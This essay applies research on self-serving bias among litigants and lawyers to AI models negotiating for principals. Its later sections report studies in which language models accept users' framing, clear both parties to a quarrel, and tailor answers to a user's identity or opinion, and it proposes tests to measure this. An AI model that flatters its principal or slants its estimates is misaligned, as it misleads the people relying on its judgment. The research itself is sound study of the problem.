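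The motorcycle experiments, however, suggest that the bias comes from selective evaluation of information, as Babcock and Loewenstein conclude in their review. After bargaining, participants rated how important a judge would find each of 16 arguments, eight for the plaintiff and eight for the defendant, on a scale from 0 to 10. In the 2019 replication, Hippel and Hoeppner found that biased weighing of the legal arguments fully accounted for the lower settlement rate among people who knew their side before reading.

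The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Thompson and Loewenstein asked people to rate only the facts they had remembered. A teacher who dismissed one of the board's arguments while reading would be less likely to remember it an hour later, and so less likely to rate it. Thompson and Loewenstein raise this possibility themselves. The list of 16 arguments is a better test of how people weigh arguments because everyone rates the same items.

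In both the strike experiment and the 1995 procedure, participants answered the questions after bargaining, so their lopsided memories or ratings could partly result from having just argued for one side.

Thompson and Loewenstein note that showing people the other side's facts again should help if they have forgotten them, but may not if they discount them. A language model that has the whole file in its input doesn't need to remember it as a person does, but it can still give too little weight to the other side's facts. Discounting is therefore a greater concern than forgetting for an AI delegate.

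### Choosing the comparison

People can also pick whichever defensible standard favours them, as Messick and Sentis's respondents seem to have done. Thompson and Loewenstein describe an experiment by Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan in which two people had to divide 100 lottery tickets. A win was worth $20 to one player and $5 to the other. They could split the tickets equally or give 80 to the $5 player, which would make their expected winnings equal. The $20 player argued for the equal split and the $5 player for the 80 tickets. Negotiations failed more often when the $5 player knew both prizes and so could make that argument.

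Negotiators over teachers' pay have the same kind of choice, because they often justify a salary by pointing to similar school districts, and districts can be similar in many ways. In *Choosing the Wrong Pond*, Babcock, Wang and Loewenstein (1996) studied how negotiators in Pennsylvania made that choice. According to Scientific American's *A Fun DIY Science Goodie*, the researchers wrote to every school board president and teachers' union head in the state to ask which nearby towns were comparable to their own.

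The unions listed districts where teachers earned more than in the districts that the boards listed. Strikes were also more common where the difference in salary between the two lists was larger. (Scientific American describes the warning sign as a lack of overlap between the lists. The salary difference is the better measure, since two lists with no town in common could still imply the same pay.)

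The study shows that the pattern from the laboratory also appears among real negotiators with real contracts at stake. But Autor notes limitations including strategic answers, omitted factors and the lack of an experiment. A union leader may have sent the researchers the list that the union used in bargaining, knowing privately that it was one-sided. Years of bad relations in a district could also produce both incompatible lists and strikes. The evidence that the bias causes impasses still comes from the experiment on timing.

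This form of the bias would be hard to spot in a delegate. If a seller's delegate justifies its price with five recent sales, all five may be genuine and relevant, and the principal would have to know which sales it left out to notice the bias.

### Students, invented cases and cues from the experimenter

Most of the experimental evidence comes from students, but Babcock and colleagues doubt that practice removes the bias, since a litigant who kept doing worse at trial than expected could conclude that the judges were unfair. The Pennsylvania negotiators had experience, and studies of lawyers have found similar biases.

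The impasse rates from a mock lawsuit with about $10 at stake probably don't carry over to real lawsuits. They vary even between runs of the same case, from 28% in 1995 to 35% among the business students who did not list their weaknesses. Schweinsberg and colleagues also found that the tasks researchers use to study impasses push negotiators towards agreement, so real disputes may end in impasse more often. The difference between the two groups in the 1995 experiment is more likely to carry over, because any artificial feature of the case affected both groups.

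The strike experiments show that bias in judgments of fairness does not depend on this one accident. *Moral Property Rights in Bargaining* (2002) reports a different kind of bargaining experiment, in which claims people had acquired in the past affected their opening offers, their concessions and whether they reached a deal.

A more serious gap, which Babcock and colleagues acknowledge, is that their participants bargained for themselves. In real lawsuits, a representative often acts for a client, and defendants such as insurers may refuse a good settlement to discourage future claims. The experiments cannot show how either factor would interact with the bias, and the lack of representatives matters more for an AI delegate.

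Participants may also have been acting. Someone told to be a plaintiff may think the experimenter expects a plaintiff's opinion, and write down a high figure without believing it. Babcock and colleagues reply that the participants had money or grades at stake, but a reward for a good settlement gives people a reason to bargain hard, not to report their beliefs honestly. The bonus for an accurate guess is a better answer, although it was only a dollar and did not cover the fairness figure.

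The timing experiment also weakens this objection somewhat. Both groups knew their sides while they bargained, so both could have played the stubborn litigant if they thought the experimenter wanted that. But only those who had known their side while reading the file often failed to settle. Acting could explain this only if reading the file as a plaintiff or defendant got people further into character, which is close to saying that the reading biased them.

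Cues are a bigger problem with a language model. The motorcycle case, the judge's award and the researchers' result have been in print since the 1990s, and a model may have learned all three in training. It could then give the correct $30,560 from memory, or imitate the published bias because it recognizes the experiment. A test of a delegate needs a new case with an unpublished award.

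## How lawyers and other representatives take on a client's view

The people in the motorcycle experiments bargained for themselves and kept what they won. Lawyers bargain over someone else's money, so they are a closer comparison for an AI delegate. If lawyers judged their clients' cases as neutrally as an outsider would, the bias would probably depend on having a personal stake, and there would be little reason to expect it in an AI delegate.

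Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers’ Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, tested for this bias with 391 students in a business law course at two leading American law schools. In groups of three, they staged a Supreme Court hearing of an insider-trading case. One student argued for the petitioner (the government), one argued for the respondent (a hedge fund manager), and the third played a justice. Spamann assigned the roles effectively at random. In most semesters, the students learned their roles in class, read a short summary for 15 to 30 minutes, argued for 10 minutes, and then predicted the winner in an anonymous survey.

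About 50% of the students representing the petitioner predicted that the petitioner would win, compared with about 20% of those representing the respondent. The students had no real client and gained nothing from either answer, and most had known their roles for 40 minutes at most. In the first semester, 75 students learned their roles five days ahead, and the gap was about the same. The dispute was also about law, whereas the motorcycle case was about facts. The question was whether someone who trades on a leaked tip commits a crime if the insider who leaked it got nothing of financial value in return. American law schools train students to argue such questions both ways, but these students still showed the bias.

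Of the justices, who had no side, 40% predicted a win for the petitioner. The share was 10 points higher among the petitioner's counsel and 20 points lower among the respondent's counsel, although the difference between 10 and 20 could easily be due to chance. Spamann points out that 70% of the students acting as counsel could have been unbiased despite the 30-point gap between the two sides. The same gap would appear if 30% always predicted a win for their own side and the rest were not influenced by which side they were on.

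In the last two semesters, Spamann also showed a random half of the students a reminder before they made their prediction. It told them that they had been advocates and should now answer as a "neutral, sober observer". The reminder had no detectable effect on the bias. The gap was 26 points among students who saw it and 31 among other students who had learned their roles in class. But the experiment could have missed a large effect, because only 51 of the students who saw the reminder had acted as counsel, and the margin of error on their gap was plus or minus 26 points.

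The reminder seemed to change the students' predictions in another way. In those two semesters, 42% of the students who saw it predicted a win for the petitioner, compared with 24% of those who did not. Spamann suggests that the reminder may have pushed students towards even odds. So if a delegate's estimate moves after its principal tells it to be neutral, that change alone doesn't show that the bias has shrunk.

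These students argued the case before they predicted the result, so arguing may have biased them more than their role did. A lawyer advising on a settlement normally predicts the result before arguing the case.

More time with a case does not seem to remove the bias. In *Do Lawyers Really Believe Their Own Hype, and Should They?*, Eigen and Listokin (2012) surveyed students at four American law schools after moot court competitions, in which students argue a practice appeal. The typical student had spent more than 30 hours on the case over several weeks. The students overwhelmingly thought the legal merits favoured the side they had been randomly assigned.

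### Forecasting the award and judging what is fair

Participants in both of those experiments judged who should or would win. Stark and Milyavsky (2019), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers’ Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, asked for sums of money instead. They gave the motorcycle case, with all the amounts raised by half to allow for inflation, to 468 students from 12 law schools, who acted as counsel for one side. They offered gift cards of $50 or $100 to the ten students whose predictions came closest to the judge's award.

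Some of the students also received instructions meant to reduce the bias. Among those who did not, the plaintiff's counsel predicted an award $8,172 higher than the defendant's counsel did, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.07). Their own views of a fair settlement, whatever the judge might award, differed by $16,351, which is very unlikely to be chance. Relative to how much individual answers varied, the fairness gap was about as large as in the 1993 experiment with litigants, while the prediction gap was little more than half as large.

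Acting for somebody else may therefore reduce bias in forecasts but not in judgments of fairness. But Stark and Milyavsky also offered larger prizes for accuracy, let the students work unsupervised online, and dropped the words "neutral third party" from the fairness question, and any of these changes could have contributed to the result. With the new wording, students also gave their own opinion of what was fair, which is not quite the same as the private estimate. A researcher who asks a delegate what is fair, without specifying according to whom, may measure a larger bias than the one that affects the delegate's forecast of a trial.

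Stark and Milyavsky mainly wanted to know why some people are more biased than others. Before the students read the case, they answered 42 questions about their need for closure, a preference for any definite answer over ambiguity. Students with a higher need for closure were more biased. The bias in predictions was statistically detectable only at the top 14% of scores, while the bias in fairness judgments was detectable at all but the lowest 11%. If AI models differ as much as these students did, a finding about one model may not hold for another.

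### Lawyers' forecasts in their own cases

In *Insightful or Wishful*, Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues asked lawyers across the United States to pick a case they expected to go to trial within a year. Each lawyer named the minimum result that would count as a win and estimated the chance of getting it. The 481 lawyers whose cases ended in time put the chance at 64% on average, and 57% of them achieved their minimum. Lawyers with more than ten years in practice were no more accurate than the others.

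One reason may be that the lawyers didn't notice their mistakes. When the researchers telephoned them after the cases had ended, 66% said they had met their goal, which is more than actually had. Two-thirds of those who had missed their goal were pleased with the result anyway.

The evidence for bias is the 7-point difference between the lawyers' average forecast and their actual success rate. The most confident lawyers overestimated their chances the most, while the least confident, who gave themselves a 27% chance on average, succeeded in 48% of their cases. Random error produces both patterns, because an unusually high forecast has probably erred upwards and an unusually low one downwards, so the larger overestimates among confident lawyers aren't further evidence of bias.

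Even that difference may not come from representing a client, because lawyers often choose their field, side, firm and clients, as Eigen and Listokin point out. Suppose a lawyer considers two claims that each have a 50% chance of success, estimates one at 60% and the other at 40%, and accepts the first. The lawyer's errors average zero, but a researcher would see only the accepted case, about which the lawyer was already overconfident before representing the client.

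The results for civil cases fit this explanation. Plaintiffs' lawyers, who can turn away claims that look weak, expected to succeed in 65% of cases and did so in 52%. Defendants' lawyers also expected 65% and achieved 63%. A defendant needs a lawyer however bad the case is, so defence lawyers probably have less room to pick the cases they overrate. But plaintiffs' lawyers could also be more biased. The study also had usable results for only 56% of the 859 lawyers who made a forecast, mostly because courts postponed the other trials.

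In *Let's Not Make a Deal*, Kiser, Asher and McShane studied 2,054 California civil cases that went to trial or arbitration after each side had refused the other's last settlement offer. They counted a refusal as an error if the party's eventual result was no better than the offer. By this measure, 61.2% of plaintiffs and 24.3% of defendants made an error. These errors cost plaintiffs $43,100 on average and defendants $1,140,000.

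Even perfectly accurate forecasters could produce these figures, so they are weaker evidence of bad judgment than they seem. If a plaintiff with a 50% chance of winning $100,000 turns down $40,000, the refusal counts as an error in half of all such trials, although it gains the plaintiff $10,000 on average before legal fees. In medical malpractice cases, 80.8% of plaintiffs did no better than the offer they had refused, but a few very large verdicts raised the average award to about $235,000, compared with an average offer of about $31,000.

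The same is true of the whole sample. Weighted by the number of cases, the averages that Kiser and colleagues report give an average award of about $536,000, between the defendants' average offer of $112,000 and the plaintiffs' average demand of $667,000. Before legal fees, then, each side did better on average by refusing the other's last offer than it would have by accepting it. Many plaintiffs would still have preferred the certain money. The error rates reflect both how hard trials are to predict and how badly people predict them, and the data include no estimates by the lawyers that could separate the two.

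The researchers also warn that their results may not apply to cases that settle, since failed negotiations contain more than their share of misjudgments.

As a rough check, Kiser and colleagues looked at lawyers who also worked as mediators. Plaintiffs represented by these lawyers had an error rate of only 48.5%, perhaps because mediators are better at seeing both sides. But the defendants in those cases made more errors than usual (32%), which would also happen if the mediators had stronger cases or won more of them.

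Expert witnesses allow a cleaner comparison because researchers can give them all the same file. *More Than a Feelin’* (Knutson, Gordon and Greene, 2015) describes a 2013 study by Daniel Murrie and colleagues, in which forensic experts scored how dangerous criminal defendants were. Experts who believed the prosecution had hired them gave higher scores than those who believed they were working for the defence. The bias can therefore affect even people whose job is to assess a defendant neutrally. The experts may still have had a stake, though, since scores that please a client could bring them more work.

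### Wanting to win, or making the evidence fit together

Psychologists disagree about why representatives become biased. One explanation is that they want their side to win, so they find reasons to think it should. Engel and Glöckner (2012), in *Role-Induced Bias in Court*, describe work supporting this explanation by Dan Simon, Douglas Stenstrom and Stephen Read. Participants investigated a case of alleged cheating on behalf of either the university or the student. The researchers told them to be objective, but participants began to hope that their side would win, and those with stronger hopes were more biased.

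The other explanation, which doesn't depend on such hope, is that people make sense of conflicting evidence by fitting it into a coherent story and giving less weight to whatever doesn't fit. The side they are on determines which story they try first.

The case Engel and Glöckner used shows how this might work. Hans is accused of stealing €5,200 from his employer's safe. The safe was opened at 7:14 in the evening, and a camera filmed a car like his leaving at 7:17. A manager says she saw him at a school across town at 8:00, and that the drive takes at least 45 minutes. Someone who starts by assuming Hans is guilty will suspect that the manager got the time slightly wrong. Once the alibi looks weak, a technician's claim to have seen Hans hurrying out of the office looks more reliable, which makes the alibi look weaker still. Someone who starts by assuming he is innocent can reason the same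 way in the other direction and end up doubting the technician.

Engel and Glöckner asked 149 students to play an intern for the prosecution or the defence and spend 20 minutes outlining a closing argument. After the role ended, the students predicted how real German judges had decided the case and earned €5 if they were right. By then they had no reason to favour either side, but 64% of the prosecution interns predicted a conviction, compared with 50% of the defence interns.

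A second experiment, with 92 participants, raised the reward to €100, and the figures were 56% and 40%. The difference was about as large as before, but in a group this small it could be due to chance. The researchers paid the reward to only one in ten, so it was worth only €10 on average, about an hour's pay for a research assistant.

To find out where the bias came from, Engel and Glöckner had asked the students beforehand to rate similar evidence in everyday situations, such as a bystander who is 95% sure of having seen someone bring flowers for a colleague. After the prediction, the students rated the evidence again. In the first experiment, both sides mainly discounted the opposing evidence. On a scale from −500 to 500, prosecutors lowered their ratings of the evidence for Hans's innocence by 125 points and raised those of the evidence against him by only 10, while defenders lowered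 their ratings of the evidence against him by 55. They looked up the evidence about equally often, so a one-sided search does not explain the bias. After controlling for the changes in ratings, the researchers found no remaining effect of the role.

This favours the coherence explanation, but less strongly than it may seem. The students gave their second ratings after making their predictions, so they may have adjusted the ratings to justify those predictions. Paying for accuracy at the end removes only the reason to stay biased. The students could have formed a slanted view while writing their arguments because they wanted to win, and then been unable to drop it. The bias had also outlasted the role by only minutes, and Engel and Glöckner cite evidence that such distortions fade with time. Stark and Milyavsky's result fits the coherence explanation fairly well, because a need for closure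 is a wish for an answer, whether or not it is favourable.

Whether the bias comes from wanting to win or from needing a coherent story makes little practical difference for a human lawyer, who probably does both, but it matters more for a language model. If the bias depends on wanting to win, a delegate without that wish should not have it, unless it has learned to imitate people who do. If the bias comes from making evidence cohere, a delegate could develop it without wanting anything, since it also starts from a side and works towards a consistent case. The coherence explanation therefore predicts bias in a machine, but it is a theory of human judgment, and a model may combine evidence differently. One test would be to compare a delegate that only knows its side with one that has also drafted an argument for it. If coherence is the cause, the second should have the more biased private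 estimate.

A third experiment by Engel and Glöckner suggests that even a biased estimate may explain only part of a hard bargaining position. They told 29 participants that predicting the verdict accurately would help their own side in a plea bargain, and then asked for settlement terms. A conviction would mean a fine of 100 days' income. On average, prosecutors demanded at least 70 days and defenders would accept at most 18. The prosecutors put the chance that the defendant was guilty at 65%, and the defenders put it at 49%. If they thought conviction was as likely as guilt, negotiators who cared only about the average fine would have set limits of 65 and 49 days. The difference in estimates therefore accounts for only 16 of the 52 days between the two sides. Half of the defenders refused to settle at all. The group was very small, but a researcher who inferred the bias from the demands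 alone would have greatly overestimated it.

### Whether believing the case helps to win it

A client might still want a lawyer who believes in the case, because an advocate with doubts may let them show. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues quote an earlier paper's claim that lawyers must "feel and display overconfidence in order to attract clients". If conviction makes an advocate more persuasive, removing the bias could hurt the client.

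The economists Peter Schwardmann, Egon Tripodi and Joël van der Weele looked for self-persuasion at international debating competitions, which assign sides at random. Debaters came to believe more strongly in facts that favoured their side and grew more confident in its position. The effect was smaller than in laboratory experiments, but it persisted after an hour of debate and despite a tenfold increase in the reward for accurate answers. So even people who regularly argue both sides of a question persuade themselves. They may do so because belief helps them win, but it could equally be a by-product of preparing a speech.

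The moot court results count against the idea that belief helps. Eigen and Listokin found that legal writing instructors rated overconfident students as worse advocates. Knutson and colleagues take this to mean that overestimating a case harms the client. But weaker students may also overlook the flaws in their case, and so both overrate it and fail to answer the obvious objections. Conviction might matter more in front of a jury, which can see the advocate's face and hear their voice, than in work that writing instructors grade.

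An AI delegate that negotiates in writing has no face or voice to reveal its doubts, and it can argue forcefully for a claim that it privately rates as weak. It would therefore gain less than a human advocate from believing its own case. But that belief would do just as much harm when the principal asks whether to accept an offer, a question on which human lawyers owe their clients candid advice. A researcher could test whether belief improves a delegate's arguments at all by running the same model many times on one case and having readers who don't know its private estimates judge whether the arguments from the more optimistic runs are more persuasive.

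## How a principal's framing changes an AI delegate's judgment

When the bicycle seller sets up her delegate, she describes the new wheels, tells it that it is acting for her, and mentions that she hopes to get $240. Each of these could raise the delegate's private estimate for a different reason. Her description is one-sided because it leaves out the cracked mudguard. Knowing whose side it is on may affect how the delegate weighs the facts, as it did with law students who had known their side for less than an hour. Mentioning $240 may also encourage sycophancy, with the delegate raising its estimate toward the price she wants.

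How to correct a delegate's inflated estimate depends on what caused it. A fuller brief helps if the delegate was missing facts, but it does little if the delegate discounts the buyer's facts because it works for the seller, or if it tells the seller what she hopes to hear.

### What a careful reader makes of a one-sided brief

A delegate that takes its brief at face value can be misled even if every sentence in the brief is true. Suppose that half of all used bicycles have worn brakes, and that 90% of sellers with good brakes mention them, while only 20% of sellers with worn brakes do. One seller's brief says nothing about brakes. Out of 100 sellers, 5 with good brakes and 40 with worn brakes would not mention them, so the chance that her brakes are worn is 40 in 45, or 89%. If new brakes cost $30, the delegate should take about $27 off its estimate of the bicycle's value. A delegate that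 ignored the omission would take off $15, and one that assumed the brakes were good would take off nothing.

The right discount depends on why the brief doesn't mention the brakes. If sellers rarely think to mention them, whatever the brakes' condition, the omission isn't evidence either way and the chance stays at 50%. A delegate therefore needs some idea of how principals write briefs. It can also ask the seller about the brakes, which would be more reliable than calculating the odds.

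Two delegates who discount their briefs correctly may still disagree about a particular dispute because their briefs differ. But over a large and representative set of disputes, each side's average estimate should equal the average award, so the prediction gap should be close to zero. If a gap persists across many disputes, at least one side's delegates are not discounting their briefs properly.

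Some evidence suggests that language models question a user's account less than people do. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a test of sycophancy, compared models' answers to requests for advice with people's answers. The models accepted the user's framing in 88% of cases, compared with 60% for people. A language model graded the answers, and it may have overcounted acceptance. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026), two people checked a sample of similar grades. In the cases where they agreed with each other, they found that 30% of answers accepted the user's framing, while the automatic grader's figure was 52%. The difference between models and people is more trustworthy than either percentage, since the same grader scored both sets of answers.

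### Swapping sides to measure each cause

This table uses invented figures to show how a researcher could separate the effect of the role from the effect of the brief in the lawsuit with a neutral estimate of 50.

| What the model receives | Estimate when acting for the plaintiff | Estimate when acting for the defendant | Prediction gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full file, no side | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Full file and a side | 54 | 46 | 8 |
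| One-sided brief and a side | 58 | 42 | 16 |

In the second row, the two models read the same file except for the sentence that names their side, so the gap of 8 comes from the role. In the third row, each model receives the brief its principal would write, and the gap grows to 16. With legal fees of 5 on each side, or 10 in total, the case could still settle at a gap of 8 but not at 16.

Comparing both estimates with one from a model that has no side shows whether they have moved away from neutral in opposite directions. Estimates of 60 and 52 would also differ by 8, but both would be above neutral, which suggests that something other than the side is raising them.

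Giving the one-sided briefs to models that have no side would also help. If those models answered 57 and 43, the briefs alone would produce a gap of 14 points. Adding the role would then contribute only 2 more, compared with 8 when the role is added first, because the two causes overlap. A researcher who tests only one order could easily attribute the gap to the wrong cause.

To detect sycophancy, an experiment has to vary the principal's hopes independently of which side the principal is on. For example, the plaintiff could write in one version of the brief that it expects a large award, and in another that it would be relieved to get anything. If the role causes the bias, the plaintiff's delegate should give an estimate above 50 in both versions. If the delegate is agreeing with its principal, its estimate should be higher with the optimistic brief than with the pessimistic one.

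### Summaries of Swiss court decisions

*Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer, 2025) examined whether giving a model a role changes what it includes in a summary of a court decision. OpenAI's o1 and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B each summarized 200 decisions of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, half of them criminal cases and half private-law disputes. Each model summarized every decision four times, once as a judge, once as an attorney for each side, and once with no role. The attorneys were a prosecutor and a defence attorney in the criminal cases, and attorneys for the plaintiff and the respondent in the private-law cases.

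Other language models then listed the facts in each decision, labelled each fact as favourable, unfavourable or neutral to one party, and checked which facts each summary included. The favourability score is the share of the decision's favourable facts that the summary included minus the share of its unfavourable facts that the summary included. For example, a summary that included 60% of the facts favourable to the defence and 50% of the unfavourable ones would score 0.10.

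Summaries by attorneys for the defence, the plaintiff and the respondent included fewer facts than those by a judge or with no role. But the omissions barely favoured their clients, and the effects on favourability were small and uneven:

| Role of the summarizing model | Score with GPT-4o as grader | Score with a DeepSeek model as grader |
|---|---|---|
| **Criminal cases (positive favours the defence)** | | |
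| Defence attorney | 0.012 | 0.041 |
| Prosecutor | 0.001 | 0.019 |
| No role | 0.047 | 0.048 |
| **Private-law cases (positive favours the plaintiff)** | | |
| Plaintiff's attorney | 0.022 | −0.019 |
| Respondent's attorney | 0.006 | −0.044 |
| No role | 0.032 | −0.040 |

Swapping sides moved the score in the expected direction in all four comparisons, but only by 1.1 to 2.5 percentage points. Scores varied by about that much or more depending on which models were used. Summaries written without an assigned role sometimes scored higher than those written for the party concerned, most clearly in the criminal cases. Experts' summaries on a Swiss law blog had the same average scores as the defence attorney's. Only the difference between opposing sides is therefore informative, since a positive score alone is not a sign of partisanship.

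The private-law cases are the fairer comparison because both attorneys received the same kind of instructions. In the criminal cases, the prompt told the prosecutor to consider evidence on both sides, as Swiss law requires, but told the defence attorney to support the client and rebut objections. This difference could explain why the role seemed to matter more for the court's legal reasoning than for the facts. In criminal cases, the defence attorney's summaries were about 7 points more favourable to the defence than the prosecutor's. In private-law cases, the plaintiff's attorney was less than 1 point more favourable to the plaintiff by GPT-4o's count, and 2.4 points less favourable by the DeepSeek model's.

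Human readers saw a much stronger slant. Three people with Swiss legal training read summaries of ten cases, five of them criminal. They judged all of o1's defence summaries favourable to the defence, compared with fewer than 20% of its prosecution summaries. The two results are compatible because a summary can include the same facts but put the helpful ones first and argue against the others, which is roughly what the prompt had asked the defence attorney to do.

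Cho and colleagues call this pattern motivated reasoning, but an attorney who privately expected to lose could write the same summary, and the researchers did not ask the models who should have won. The summaries could still distort a delegate's judgment later. For example, a delegate acting for the plaintiff might condense a long file into one-sided notes and then estimate the award from them. The researchers warn that small biases may grow when one step of an automated process relies on a summary from an earlier step.

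A role can also change a model's verdict even when it doesn't assign the model a side. In *Judge AI* (2026), GPT reviewed a criminal conviction, first as an appeal judge and then as a legal scholar assessing the trial court's decision. When precedent called for a reversal, GPT disagreed with the trial court much more often as a scholar than as a judge. Its answers as a scholar also depended on how sympathetic the defendant was, which had not happened with any of the researchers' other prompts. But GPT was answering a slightly different question as a scholar, so the change of role may not fully explain these differences.

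### Judging one's own share

A delegate does not keep what it wins, but in some experiments the model itself has received a share. If a model favours itself once it is given a share, it may also favour a principal when it negotiates for one.

Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, asked four models for the fairest way to divide a few goods among people who valued them differently. In one version the model was an outside planner, and in another with the same structure it was one of the recipients. Becoming a recipient changed the answers of all four models but made no significant difference to those of human respondents.

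When the researchers put the model in each recipient's place in turn, it sometimes gave itself more and sometimes sacrificed its own share to benefit others. An average over all the positions could hide this. If a model takes 6 too many in one position and 6 too few in another, its average bias is zero even though the role distorted both answers. Anyone running a side-swap test should therefore report the bias in each position as well as the average.

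Some of the changes may also have occurred because the task was hard. In the planner's version, GPT-4o proposed the perfectly equal division only once in 100 attempts, and the other three models never did. But when the researchers offered a list of possible divisions for the same problem, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the equal one more than 80% of the time. A model's open-ended answer may therefore reflect the division it managed to find rather than the one it would judge fairest. All four models are now old, and newer ones are better at this sort of arithmetic.

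Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Like Us?*, tested more recent models alongside some older ones. They told each model that it was one of four pirates dividing ten items, gave it a value for each item, and asked whether its share was acceptable. In one example, the pirate valued the whole treasure at $236 and received items worth $73, where an exact quarter would have been $59. Each model answered the same questions that 150 people had answered.

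Most models accepted shares less often than people did. The researchers compared responses to shares that met one of three common standards of fairness, such as being worth at least a quarter of the total. When participants could see only their own share, people accepted 80% of these shares, while GPT-5.6 Terra, the newest model in the study, accepted 33%. When participants could see everyone's share, people accepted 86% and GPT-5.6 Terra accepted 19%.

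In another version, participants could swap shares with another pirate. All the models made more than 80% of the swaps that would benefit both pirates, while people made fewer than half. But people sometimes accepted a worse share to help someone else, which most models never did. Three of the models were also more likely than people to make swaps that helped only themselves.

These results show that models can be strict about their own shares, but they do not establish self-serving bias. Every question was about the model's own share, and the models might have held another pirate's share to the same standard. Strictness alone does not rule out a deal, since two delegates who each insist on exactly half of the gains can agree to split them equally, while two who each insist on 55% because they consider it fair cannot agree on any split.

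Han and colleagues point out that indivisible goods often can't be divided exactly fairly, so a model that is strict about fairness might reject terms its principal would have accepted. They also found that the standard a model applied depended on the question. In their written reasoning, three models mostly compared a share with a proportional share or with what others had received when asked whether it was acceptable. When asked whether to swap, they mostly considered their own gain. A seller who asks her delegate "Is $225 fair?" may therefore get an answer based on a different standard than if she asks "Should I take $225?"

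### When both parties hear that they did nothing wrong

ELEPHANT tested whether models side with whoever is speaking by presenting the same quarrel from each party's point of view. It started with 1,591 posts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole", where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the writer was in the wrong. Readers had sided with the writer in every post. GPT-4o then rewrote each story in the other party's voice. In one pair that Klem and Peters quote, a 15-year-old asks whether it was wrong to get angry with a mother who went out for drinks without making dinner, and the mother asks whether it was wrong to go.

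The model may answer only that the writer was or was not in the wrong. Its score is the share of conflicts in which it clears both parties:

both-sides score = conflicts in which the model clears both writers ÷ all conflicts

Across 11 models, the average score was 48%. Cheng and colleagues argue that a person with consistent values would side with only one party, whatever those values were.

A high score could also mean that the model is lenient. It may judge that neither the mother nor the teenager behaved badly, but the two permitted answers don't include that verdict. A model that ignored the stories and cleared a random 70% of writers would score 49% (0.7 × 0.7). Telling the story a third time from an outsider's point of view and asking who was at fault would help distinguish leniency from agreement with the user.

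In *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, Wang (2026) found that 52% of the rewritten stories had lost important details. When Wang kept only the faithful versions, the measured rate of sycophancy fell by 13 percentage points but remained substantial. The test therefore partly measures the effect of a one-sided brief. If the mother's version leaves out what made her look bad, a model that clears her may be judging correctly from what it has read.

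Klem and Peters repeated the test with four newer models and 1,000 of the conflicts. They used each model both through its application programming interface (API), which developers use to build their own products, and through the consumer app, where they collected the answers in May 2026.

| Model | Cleared both parties through the API | Cleared both parties in the app |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11% | 21% |
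| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82% | 43% |

Through the API, three of the four models scored far below the earlier average of 48%, so language models do not inevitably side with both parties. Newer models can still do so most of the time, as DeepSeek's score of 82% shows. Chance explains little of this, because 91% of the conflicts gave the same result in all three runs of the app test.

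Companies that build delegates normally use the API, so the API scores are more relevant to them. But the score was roughly twice as high in three of the consumer apps as through the API, and almost half as high in DeepSeek's. Consumer apps often add the provider's own instructions and other features, and Klem and Peters could not tell which feature caused the changes. A delegate's system prompt and brief might change its behaviour just as much, so a developer would have to test the finished delegate as well as the model it runs on.

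A delegate that agrees with its principal can also make the principal more stubborn. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In experiments with 2,405 participants, even one conversation with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it. If a seller asks her delegate whether the buyer is being unreasonable and it agrees, she may raise the lowest price she will accept.

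### Who the principal is and what the principal thinks

A model can also use a user's identity to guess what they want to hear. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, asked 13 models to comment on news items about political disputes. They varied whether the model received a description of the user's political type and whether the user expressed an opinion. Three other models then rated each response from −10 (left) to 10 (right).

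Some models reacted mainly to the user's stated opinion and others mainly to the user's identity. Llama 3.3 70B's responses differed by 10.3 points between right-wing and left-wing opinions, but by only 4.6 points between right-wing and left-wing types of user. Kimi K2.5's responses differed by 15.8 points between the two types of user and moved slightly away from stated opinions. Across the 13 models, susceptibility to opinion and susceptibility to identity were negatively correlated (−0.76). A delegate that ignores its principal's stated hopes may therefore still shift its estimate after learning that the principal is an insurance company.

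The researchers also gave five of the models a political persona through the system prompt. This changed each model's starting position but had almost no effect on how far the user could move it, which supports measuring the effect of a role separately from the effect of agreeing with the user. The user's identity and opinion together moved each model by an average of 3.8 to 7.1 points, whereas their separate effects added up to 6.6 to 10.5 points.

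The models also left out one side's facts more often when they had more information about the user. They did so in 9% of responses when the user gave no personal information, 28% when the user stated an opinion, and 39% when the model had both the user's opinion and political type. A delegate could do the same when it tells its principal how strong the other side's case is. But political commentary has no correct answer, unlike a forecast of an award, and a model that has information about its reader's politics may treat it as a request to tailor its comments.

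A delegate can shift towards its principal's view without being sycophantic. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) propose that three conditions must hold for an answer to be sycophantic: the user gives a cue, the answer moves towards it, and the answer becomes less well grounded as a result. If the seller shows her delegate a receipt for the bicycle's new wheels and it raises its estimate by what they add to the price, the third condition fails because the delegate has learned something relevant. If she writes that the bicycle is surely worth $240 and the estimate rises from $215 to $230, all three conditions hold. If the delegate replies warmly but keeps its estimate at $215, the reply is not sycophantic because the estimate hasn't moved towards hers.

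### A changed judgment or a performance

When a model clears the mother in one conversation and the teenager in another, it may have judged the quarrel differently each time, or it may hold the same view in both and say what suits its listener. The experiments cannot show which, because none of them asked a model with a side for a private estimate and compared it with a known outcome. The models wrote summaries for clients, gave verdicts to the people involved, or judged shares that had no agreed answer.

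A better test would be to ask the delegate in a separate exchange what a judge will award, and tell it that neither its principal nor the other side will see the answer. The question should come before the bargaining, since a model's confidence can also rise while it argues. The researcher would then score the estimate by the square of its error against the actual award, a common rule under which exaggerating never improves the expected score. For example, if the award is equally likely to be 0 or 100, the average penalty is 2,500 for an estimate of 50 and 2,516 for an estimate of 54.

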